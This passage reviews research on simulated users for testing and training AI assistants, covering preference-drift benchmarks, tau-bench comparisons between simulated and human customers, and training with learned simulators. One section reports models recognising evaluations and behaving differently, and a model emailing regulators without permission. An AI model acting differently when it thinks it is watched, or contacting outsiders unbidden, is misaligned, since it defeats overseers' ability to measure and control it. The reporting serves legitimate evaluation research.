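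*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has assistants carry out tasks, such as ordering food and booking travel, for 56 simulated users with over 2,000 preferences between them. People curated the users and their preferences. Between some tasks, a user gains, loses or changes a preference. The assistant is not told about the change, but it can read new conversations and records of what the user has browsed, bought and reviewed, many of which are irrelevant. This is closer to the data a real company would have than a tidy series of hints.

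Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50.3% of tasks on average over four attempts and succeeding on all four attempts in 33.7% of tasks. Even when the researchers gave the assistants the correct current preferences, Claude models averaged only 51.2% and DeepSeek models 52.7%. Most failures must therefore come from something other than missing a change, such as choosing a popular restaurant over one that suits the user. The researchers based the mix of users on real-world statistics, but they acknowledge that the constructed histories may not capture the full diversity of real behaviour.

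### Four shapes of drift

In a plan with one to five steps, every change replaces an old preference with a new one. Hossain and colleagues wanted to distinguish between several patterns of change when they developed CAPTURE, a memory system meant to tell a user's real changes of mind from false preferences that somebody has planted in a document. To train and test it, they created 480 simulated users with five short histories each, and kept 96 of the users for the final test.

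One history per user contains a real change in preference, which follows one of four patterns. In abrupt drift, a single message replaces the old preference. Gradual drift follows an S-shaped curve over three to five messages. In recurring drift, the user switches two or three times between two preferences she has held before. In a context switch, she holds two preferences at once for different parts of her life, like the chief executive who wants direct answers at work and Socratic questions on holiday. The program sets the pattern and the point where it begins, and a language model writes the messages.

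A single score for "handling change" can mislead because it hides differences between these patterns. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less the user would like the chosen reply than the best safe one available, on a scale from 0 to 1. On abrupt drift, CAPTURE and a simple system that favours recent messages both scored 0.26, so a benchmark with only abrupt changes would have shown no difference between them. CAPTURE had lower regret on gradual drift (0.23 against 0.28), recurring drift (0.31 against 0.39) and context switches (0.28 against 0.35).

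For context switches, the right response is usually to limit the old preference to one setting. CAPTURE did this 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a system that overwrites an old preference whenever a new message contradicts it.

Some of the other histories contain sarcasm, typing errors or weak hints that could be mistaken for a change in preference. CAPTURE wrongly stored 8.9% of these as new preferences, and the system that favours recent messages stored 41.2%. The recency system was slightly better at following real changes, with 85.7% against CAPTURE's 83.5%, so a test containing only real changes would have favoured it.

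The timescale is much shorter than HorizonBench's six months. Messages are typically eight hours apart, so 20 messages at that spacing would span just over six days. Gaps can be as long as two weeks, but many of these users revise their tastes within days. Such quick changes are believable for how someone wants a particular report written, but less so for preferences an assistant should remember for years.

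Hossain and colleagues also recruited 40 people, who each used an assistant for four to six sessions over two or three weeks. The assistant had no memory, so it could not adapt to them. After each session, the participants marked each preference that a program had extracted from their messages as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or wrong. The researchers then ran the memory systems on the recorded conversations. A judge preferred CAPTURE's replies to those of an assistant without memory 67.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the overwriting system. With simulated users, the figures had been 71.5% and 66.1%. CAPTURE's lead over the overwriting system was therefore fairly similar in the two tests, at 4.5 points with real users and 5.4 with simulated ones.

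This is better evidence than most of these projects have, but it only concerns the memory system. The researchers did not check whether, or how often, the participants' preferences changed in the four ways the generator assumes. The participants' own labels would be a reasonable place to start such a check, since they separate lasting preferences from temporary ones and from those tied to a setting.

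### Recommendations that rewrite the profile

In all the designs so far, the user's preferences change in the same way whatever the assistant does. In some simulators of recommender systems, the changes depend on what is recommended. After each round of recommendations, the language model reflects on what the user has seen and rewrites her profile, which then guides her next choices. These simulators use the reflection step from the 2023 generative agents to change preferences on purpose. For example, a recommender that offers only jazz can turn a simulated user who enjoys it into a jazz fan.

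The program determines when the profile changes, but the model determines what changes and by how much. If the model tends to turn one enjoyable experience into a strong, lasting preference, every recommender will appear to have great influence. A team can run the same simulated user with two recommenders and compare the resulting profiles, which is the comparison Carroll and colleagues call for. Each recommender would need several runs, because the model might write different profiles even after identical recommendations. The difference would still reflect how readily the model changes the profile, which may be very different from how readily a person's preferences change.

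### Preferences the user reveals late

Preferences can also seem to change because the user reveals them late. *ACCORD* (2026) tests assistants on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks in which users forget to mention things, compromise, and discover new wishes. The test's designers write all the preferences before the conversation and set rules for when the simulated user may reveal them.

For example, a user wants strawberry protein powder and will settle for vanilla, but she mentions vanilla only after the assistant tells her that strawberry is unavailable. Her taste hasn't changed, and she would presumably ask for strawberry again next month. She also wants a tub with 19 servings, but her instructions tell her to reveal this only if the assistant mentions that number. *ACCORD* treats the preference for 19 servings as one that forms during the conversation. Slovic's work on constructed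 preferences suggests that people do form preferences this way, but the simulated user has this one in her prompt from the start. It is also hard to imagine a real shopper discovering a preference for 19 servings when she hears the number.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results in both domains, satisfying every preference in 29.1% of the shopping tasks and 21.0% of the travel tasks. With ordinary prompting, it scored 0.80 out of 1 on shopping preferences that the user had simply left out, but 0.23 on those that something in the conversation had to trigger.

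The simulated user caused some of the failures. When the assistant mentioned the right value, the simulator revealed the matching preference in only 78.2% of shopping cases and 75.0% of travel cases, even with a second model checking its replies. This doesn't explain most of the gap in the shopping scores, but an assistant shouldn't lose marks because the simulator failed to reveal a preference. The researchers found the problem by testing each rule separately, and others who build simulated users could usefully do the same. They did not compare the simulator with real shoppers, and they say that real users are noisier and may behave in ways their four categories leave out.

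To test a single purchase, a simulator may not need to model any preference change beyond late expression. Late expression would not help the team with the six-month question, because what the user reveals in one conversation does not change what she will want in the next.

### Whether simulated change resembles real change

OmniBehavior compares the daily drift in interests of real users of the Kuaishou video app with that of the synthetic speakers in LoCoMo. The real users scored 0.63 and the synthetic speakers 0.17. This looks like strong evidence that simulated people are far too constant.

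Scores of this kind are easiest to understand through the Jaccard distance, a common measure of how much two sets differ:

drift = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of interests a user shows on one day and B the set she shows on the next. The fraction is the number of interests that appear on both days divided by the number that appear on either. Suppose that on Monday a user watches videos about cooking, football, fishing, phones and comedy. On Tuesday she watches cooking, football, fishing, dance, cars and travel. Three of the eight interests appear on both days, so her drift is 1 − 3/8, or 0.63. If she had kept all five of Monday's interests on Tuesday and added only travel, her drift would be 1 − 5/6, or 0.17.

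Neither figure shows that she has changed her mind. Someone who watches only cooking on odd days and only football on even days has a drift of 1 every day, though their tastes may have been the same for years. The chief executive could keep discussing the same subjects after her promotion and have a drift of 0, though she now wants completely different answers.

The amount of daily activity also affects average drift, even when a user's interests never change. A user with ten fixed interests who shows four of them each day, chosen at random, has an average drift of 0.73, which is higher than the real users' score. If she shows eight of the ten each day, her average drift is 0.33.

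This makes it risky to compare a video app with a set of chats. Kuaishou's users watch many short videos that the platform helps to choose, so its recommender may cause some of the drift. LoCoMo's speakers are acquaintances catching up on a few life events, and friends tend to return to the same subjects. A fairer comparison would be between two sets of chats, or at least between data with the same number of interests per day.

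Real users in OmniBehavior also had fairly steady habits, such as how often they liked or bought things. So a person can watch something new every day and still be recognisable by these habits after three months. A simulator should probably reproduce both the daily changes in subject and the mostly stable habits.

The comparison supports the narrower criticism that LoCoMo's conversations cover too little from one day to the next to represent a real user's activity. It can't show whether the newer simulators change preferences too often or too rarely, because LoCoMo was not built to model changing preferences. To find out, researchers would need to ask real people about the same preferences at regular intervals, as Li and colleagues did in their fortnightly surveys, and compare the answers with a simulator's stored preferences on matching dates, allowing for noise in the answers.

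### What separates the designs

| Design | Cause of change recorded | Preferences linked | Assistant can change them | Rates from human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench | Yes, a life event | Yes | No | How often and how far preferences change |
| LifeSim | Preferences are fixed; events prompt requests | No | No | Times and places of events |
| PersonaMem-Evo | The kind of change; a cause only if the model writes one | No | No | No |
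| CAPTURE's test users | The pattern and starting point, but no cause | No | No | No |
| Profile rewritten after recommendations | Only if the program saves each version | If the model links them | Yes | No, the model decides |
| *ACCORD* | What prompts the user to speak | No | Only what she reveals | No |

VitaBench 2.0 is closest to PersonaMem-Evo, since its designers also decide the changes beforehand and the assistant can't affect them.

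Of these designs, only HorizonBench is built to test whether an assistant can infer several new preferences from one event.

One simulator could combine most of these features. HorizonBench's linked preferences could change in CAPTURE's four patterns while the user goes through one of LifeSim's days, and *ACCORD*'s rules could determine when the user mentions any of this. Adding the assistant's influence on preferences would be harder. The rewritten profiles allow for that influence, but a language model sets its strength, and the human data in the other designs cover only when events happen and how preferences change around them.

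## Testing assistants with simulated users

Most of the evidence on whether results with simulated users hold for people comes from short tasks in which a customer wants the same thing from an assistant throughout the conversation. Unlike in HorizonBench, the simulated users' preferences don't change. These studies are still a good place to start, because a simulator that can't predict a ten-minute conversation with a customer is unlikely to predict six months of interactions correctly.

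### The test loop in τ-bench

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model plays the customers of an online shop and an airline. The assistant has a written policy to follow and a set of functions for reading and changing the company's records. Each of the 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks comes with instructions for the customer that the assistant never sees.

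In one task, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions add that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the assistant has to look up the prices, tell her both savings and process the return. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program works out the score:

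r = r_action × r_output

The first term is 1 if the database is now identical to the single correct version, and the second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each term is otherwise 0, so nobody has to judge the conversation. For this scoring to work, the designers tested each set of instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as the assistant and rewrote the instructions until only one outcome could be correct, although real customers are often less certain about what they want.

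A simulated customer can also repeat the same request as often as the tester likes, which Yao and colleagues use to measure reliability. If an assistant succeeds in c out of n attempts at a task, the chance that k attempts picked at random all succeeded is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 2, that is 15/28, or 54%. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was below 25%. Human testers could not easily supply this figure, because their frame of mind would change as they repeated the request.

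Researchers still use the loop. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), for example, extends it to ten domains and gives the simulated customers emotions. Yao and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their simulated customers, such as one who accepted a lamp without checking its features. They argued that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that assistants have to cope with all of them. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that simulated customers make the same mistakes as often as real ones do.

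### People in the simulator's place

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) checked the simulated customers against people, with GPT-4o as the assistant throughout. The first test changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that compares its own assistant with a published score could therefore see a difference of about nine points caused only by the choice of customer model.

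For the comparison with people, they recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18. They had removed names and personality cues from the instructions. To choose the 18, they ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o in both roles and took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five. They then calculated a calibration error:

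ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the assistant's success rate with simulated users on task group i, hᵢ is its success rate with people on the same group, and wᵢ is that group's share of the human conversations. In the group where the assistant always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants, a gap of 30.8 points. In the group where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with 39.0% of participants, a gap of 21.0 points. If each of the six groups has a weight of about 1/6, these two contribute (30.8 + 21.0) / 6 = 8.6 points to the total of 15.1.

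| Participants | Success with people | Success with simulator | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 50% | 15.1 |
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 50% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 50% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 50% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 50% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 50% | 17.6 |

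The simulator's average is 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulator was almost exactly right on average because its errors on individual groups of tasks cancelled out. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, its average was more than ten points too high.

Some of the calibration error comes from the method. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by their simulated results, so the simulator could only underestimate success in the 0% group and only overestimate it in the 100% group. Each task was also run only five times, and an assistant that normally completes a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs.

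A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the tasks' true success rates with the simulator are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Tasks with c successes in five runs then have an average true rate of (c + 1)/7, which is 14% for those that always failed and 57% for those that succeeded three times. If the researchers had run the same simulator many more times, the new results would have differed from the first five runs by an average of 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 points they found for US participants. The two large gaps would shrink but remain, at about 17 and 18 points, though each depends on only three tasks.

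The same problem affects an experiment with politeness. The simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, so the researchers told the simulator to use such words once or twice at most. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group, which the researchers took as a sign that the results are sensitive to the prompt. On the assumption above, about 11 would be expected to move even if the researchers repeated the test with no change.

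The differences between groups of participants are better evidence, because the simulated results are the same for every group. The gap in success between the two American dialect groups was statistically significant after allowing for age, education and experience with AI, but the differences between countries were not. The researchers recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so they can't be sure that dialect itself caused the gap. Even so, a team that relied on the simulator would not have seen the gap.

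Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. Assigning fault is partly a matter of judgement, as Yao and colleagues had blamed the assistant for 36 of 40 failures in their own sample and badly written instructions for the other four. Still, a developer who studied only the simulated failures would probably spend too much time on how the assistant uses its functions and too little on helping customers who make mistakes.

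### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

In a larger comparison, revised in July 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as the assistant on all 165 τ-bench tasks. They had 451 people in the United States play the customers, with three conversations per task, and had 31 simulators play the customers in the same tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

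The simulated customers were easier to deal with than the human participants. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", whereas GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished the task in three turns, compared with the participant's eight. In another task, the assistant opened the wrong booking. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the assistant to go ahead and add three bags to the booking. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, but the counts across all conversations also support it.

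They conclude that simulated customers put the assistant in an "easy mode". This is plausible, though the study doesn't measure how much of the extra success comes from cooperative behaviour. People also fail tasks because they misread their instructions, so a simulator that reads carefully would raise the success rate even if it were rude.

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

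USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D₁ to D₄ describe how the customer talks: style, how much information each message contains, how the customer seeks or gives clarification, and signs of annoyance or a change of plan. Each averages several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's figure M with the human figure H by the formula 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so it scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48 on politeness. Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of the assistant match people's ratings. The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1:

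| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D₁) | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information per message (D₂) | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification (D₃) | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors (D₄) | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Success rates, 100(1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the assistant (Eval) | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average (USI) | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Style accounts for about 7 points of the 16.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, ratings for nearly 4, and success rates for less than 1. DeepSeek-V3.1's calibration error was 11.9 points, while separate groups of people differed by 8.1. These figures are more reliable than Seshadri and colleagues' 15.1 because Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by their average success across all the simulators, so luck in one simulator's runs has little effect on the grouping.

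The index can therefore mislead a team that only wants to know how often its assistant will succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest index of the 31, at 60.3, but also the lowest calibration error, at 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people. It wrote very unlike a customer, but the assistant succeeded with it about as often as with people on both easy and hard tasks. Builders often choose a simulator by how lifelike it seems. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five in-house experts rated the realism of six models in ten scenarios, and the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5 on that basis. This is a sensible way to check whether the conversations look right, but a simulator could pass and still give the wrong success rates.

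### Better models are not always better users

A model's general ability predicted its index poorly, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, while Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than the older, smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The decline is mostly in how the models talk, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error was slightly lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The pattern may not hold for today's best models, because the newest of the 31 models date from early 2026 and AgentPersonaBench found that later models follow personas well.

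One likely reason for the weak link is that a customer has to stick to their own goal, whereas a good assistant goes along with the other person. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistant models told to play a user slipped back into the assistant's role in 20% to 60% of conversations. Models trained on users' messages stayed in the user's role in 91% to 98% of conversations. However, the four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested all scored below 70 on their index, and one sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

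Telling the simulator how real customers behave did not fix the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the calibration error rose from 18 points to 29. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A change that makes one habit more human can therefore make others less so, though this was only one prompt on one model, and a better prompt might work.

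### Ratings from simulated users

Zhou and colleagues tested how well simulated users rate an assistant, looking closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as those of most other models. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as human participants, and its scores were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale for overall performance and 55% for human likeness. It was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task was complete. The gap in human likeness may be partly because participants saw the assistant's intermediate reasoning and function calls on their screens, which some said made it seem long-winded.

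The results of the automatic database check did not match participants' judgments much better. Participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses most of what customers care about. That seems right for qualities such as efficiency and smoothness, but participants are not always better judges of success, because a customer can't see the database. For example, a customer may be happy that the assistant promised a refund, then later find that it refunded the wrong item.

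### The participants were playing a part too

The people in both studies were paid to act out a customer from written instructions, which makes them more like the simulators than real customers are. Real customers have no instructions to misread, and they know what they ordered without checking a task description. Some of the 62.2% of failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to people may therefore be failures to follow a script. Real customers also have their own money at stake, and may be angrier or more patient than a participant with more tasks to finish.

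Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations, and kept only those in which the participant had followed the task and played the character well enough. Screening is normal in paid studies, and theirs was fairly accurate when checked against 51 conversations labelled by one of the researchers. But it probably removed some of the careless and uncooperative behaviour that simulators lack, so the true gap between simulated and human users may be wider than the published one. Neither study can show how much simulated users differ from customers with problems of their own.

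### Where simulated users were informative

Two projects report more encouraging results. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants. In each conversation, a crowdworker used one assistant for maths tutoring or for writing a document, then rated the assistant out of ten. The crowdworkers chose their own maths problems and topics, so they were closer to real users than the τ-bench participants. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

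With an ordinary prompt, the simulated users were wordy and polite. The researchers then added a profile of each real user, covering such things as message length, how often the person asked for clarification, and what they already knew. They measured success by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Their headline figures compare 27 averages, one for each assistant at each level of difficulty or for each type of document. On that measure, profiles raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. The results look different at other levels of detail:

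| Ratings compared | Tutoring, ordinary prompt | Tutoring, profile | Writing, ordinary prompt | Writing, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 averages | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The bottom row matters most to someone choosing a tutor, and the ordinary prompt's result there was already excellent. With nine assistants, a correlation of 0.97 means that about two pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places. The profiles made this ranking slightly worse, though with so few assistants the difference could be chance. The ranking of writing assistants was poor with or without profiles, but people's average ratings for seven of the nine fell between 8.45 and 8.82, which left little difference to rank them by.

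The correlations for single conversations are low partly because people disagree. When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time. The profiles only slightly improved predictions of these individual ratings.

GPT-4o also extracted each profile from the same real conversation that the simulated one was meant to match. The profile therefore contains traces of how that person responded to that assistant, such as how they took its corrections. A team with a new assistant has no such conversations, but it can reuse profiles from people who used older assistants. Dou and colleagues did this to test 18 models, though they did not check those results with new users.

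Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, studied a narrower task with more data. They gave people 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement, and had them work out the answers by chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. This produced 7,336 conversations. They then tested simulated users on questions they had set aside, by comparing the share of correct answers on each question with the share that people got right:

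| Method | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: average error | Llama: correlation | Llama: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user, assistant answers the question directly | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Prompted simulator from earlier work | 0.50 | 18 points | 0.43 | 22 points |
| Chang and colleagues' simulator, prompted | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| The same, fine-tuned on real conversations | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

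Fine-tuning on real conversations clearly helped. Before fine-tuning, the simulated users made too few mistakes and got far too many questions right every time. But for Llama, testing with no simulated user (top row) predicted people's results better than either prompted simulator, and nearly as well as the fine-tuned one.

Part of the 15- and 17-point errors must be sampling noise, because the researchers ran ten simulated conversations per question and included questions with as few as five human answers. If people get a question right 70% of the time, the share of correct answers in a sample of five will differ from that figure by 17 points on average. The fine-tuned simulator may therefore be more accurate than the table suggests. The correlations also measure how well simulators predict which questions are hard, not which assistant is better. ChatBench included only two assistants, one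 of them obviously stronger, so it could hardly test whether simulators rank assistants correctly.

### Ranking assistants and predicting their success

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know which is better, but a company that will release an assistant only if it can settle 60% of requests needs to know the actual rate. Bernard and Balog's two-simulator example shows that a correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct rates. The comparisons with humans help explain when simulators can get each right.

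Let h be an assistant's success rate with people and b the amount that the simulator adds to it. For assistants A and B, the simulated difference is:

(h_A + b_A) − (h_B + b_B) = (h_A − h_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If the simulator inflates both assistants' success rates equally, the last bracket is zero and the ranking is unchanged. Suppose A succeeds with 64% of people and B with 60%. A simulator that adds 14 points to each, roughly the largest excess that Zhou and colleagues found, gives 78% and 74%. Both rates are much too high, but A is still ahead. If B is especially good with polite customers who explain everything, the simulator might add 14 points to B but only 6 to A. B would then lead by 74% to 70%, and the developer would release the worse assistant.

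Neither τ-bench study could test for this, because each had people talk to only one assistant. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant and found that the order of five simulators, from most to least lifelike, was largely the same. This doesn't show whether the simulators rank assistants correctly.

There is some evidence that b varies. In the *SimulatorArena* tutoring tasks, 65% of real students reached the right answer with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 84% of simulated ones in the later test. For Mistral Large 2, the figures were 70% and 64%, so the simulator reversed the assistants' order. The two sets of problems were similar but not identical, and with about 50 conversations per assistant, the reversal could easily be chance. *ChatBench* gives a reason to expect such reversals, or at least distorted gaps between assistants. GPT-4o beat Llama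 by 25 points when the models answered alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. People left out parts of the question, which hurt GPT-4o, and sometimes caught mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. A simulated user that does neither will tend to exaggerate the difference between a strong assistant and a weak one.

A large lead with several different simulators is therefore fairly good evidence that one assistant is better. A lead of three or four points is not good evidence unless people have also tested at least a few of the same assistants. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants widely with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. Researchers can also use human results to correct the simulated rates statistically. The simulator's accuracy matters more if developers train an assistant against it, because the assistant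 may learn whatever the simulator rewards.

### Whether the assistant notices

How much a simulator adds could also depend on whether the assistant recognises the test and behaves differently. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two ways researchers measure this recognition. Unprompted awareness means the model mentions being tested without being asked, while prompted awareness means it can tell a test from real use when asked. A model may be able to recognise a test but never think about whether it is in one, so prompted figures are closer to an upper limit.

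In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, and only 5.38% of those from real use. Most of the clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A chat with a simulated customer has fewer clues like these, so assistants may find it harder to recognise as a test.

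Models can still distinguish conversations with a simulated user from real ones. In Petri, an automated safety test, one model plays the user and also makes up the results of the assistant's function calls. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed the tested models pairs of transcripts, one from Petri and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose Petri half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. The researchers then had a copy of the tested model criticise each of the simulator's messages and pick the most natural version, which raised these rates to only 26%, 7% and 6%.

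The assistants' behaviour also changed when the tests became more realistic. Ratings of worrying behaviour rose for three of the four models in the study and fell for GPT-5.5. The study doesn't show how much of this change depended on whether the models recognised that they were being tested, because the more realistic tests also contained different events. Harmful requests were subtler and more gradual, and GPT-5.5 no longer encountered the blatant wrongdoing that had led it to email regulators without permission.

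Assistants may recognise which model is playing the user. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that language models can often identify the family of the model they are talking to, especially if it is their own, and that knowing this can lead them to adapt to its abilities or to the preferences of a judge whose identity they know. A simulator built on one company's model might therefore favour that company's assistants, which would distort a ranking. None of these studies checked whether an assistant treats a customer differently after recognising it as a simulation, so it is unknown how much this affects tests like τ-bench.

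Using real messages avoids most of the clues that a conversation is a test. Williams and colleagues took people's conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these replays as tests about as rarely as it did real use. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. They predicted the rates themselves less reliably, and in one case the true rate was 21 times the forecast. A replay also stops after one reply and, like any log, doesn't record what the user wanted.

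## Training assistants with simulated users

An assistant learns to suit the simulated user it trains with, so a poor simulator may produce a poor assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters by training copies of one assistant with different simulators and having people compare some of the results.

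### How the training works

Each practice conversation has a goal, such as converting a website to a PDF. A language model wrote these goals by summarising real conversations from WildChat. The simulated user has the goal in its prompt, but the assistant has to work it out from the messages. The two take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation or each has had five turns. Two other language models then read the conversation and the goal, and each gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how well the assistant met the goal, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. The average of the two scores is the reward.

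Suh and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares each conversation's score with the group's mean. They ran five conversations per group. Suppose the five score 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The mean is 6.4, so training makes the assistant's replies in the conversations that scored 7 and 8 more likely and its replies in the other three less likely. One training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

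In this kind of training, the simulated user is the environment that the assistant adapts to:

uₜ₊₁ ~ U(· | z, oₜ, aₜ)

The simulator U samples the user's next message uₜ₊₁ from a distribution that depends on the hidden goal z, the conversation so far oₜ and the assistant's latest reply aₜ. Each reply therefore affects what the assistant must respond to next. If the simulated users always explain themselves clearly, the assistant never learns how to respond to an unclear message such as "no, the other one".

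### Role-play and real messages compared

Suh and colleagues built four simulators on the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B:

- Plain role-play, with instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes.
- Role-play that opens with a real WildChat user's message.
- Role-play with a real opening message and a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- A learned simulator, fine-tuned on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, which also opens with a real message.

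The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model by current standards.

In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from it. They preferred the assistant trained with plain role-play to the starting assistant 50.6% of the time, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so this training had no detectable effect on their preferences. The assistant trained with the learned simulator beat the starting assistant 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%) and the role-play-trained one 57.3% of the time. Participants often found its replies more personal and natural, though sometimes too long. They found the role-play-trained assistant's replies thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

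The participants did not try the assistants from the other two simulators. Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Three language models, none of them used in training, checked each reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

| What the assistant trained with | Requirements met | Win rate over the starting assistant |
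|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real opening messages and personas both helped, but they closed only about half of the 7.9-point gap between plain role-play and the learned simulator. The opening message alone accounts for 3.0 points. In the human study, people compared two trained assistants, only one of which had practised with real opening messages and more realistic later ones. Some of its 57.3% win rate may therefore come from the openings, which a role-playing simulator can use too.

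The human study also covered only writing, where the learned simulator seems to help most. On WildBench, the share of creative-writing requirements met was 12.9 points higher for the assistant trained with it than for the one trained with plain role-play, but the two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. Across all the tasks people give assistants, the learned simulator's advantage is probably smaller than the human study suggests.

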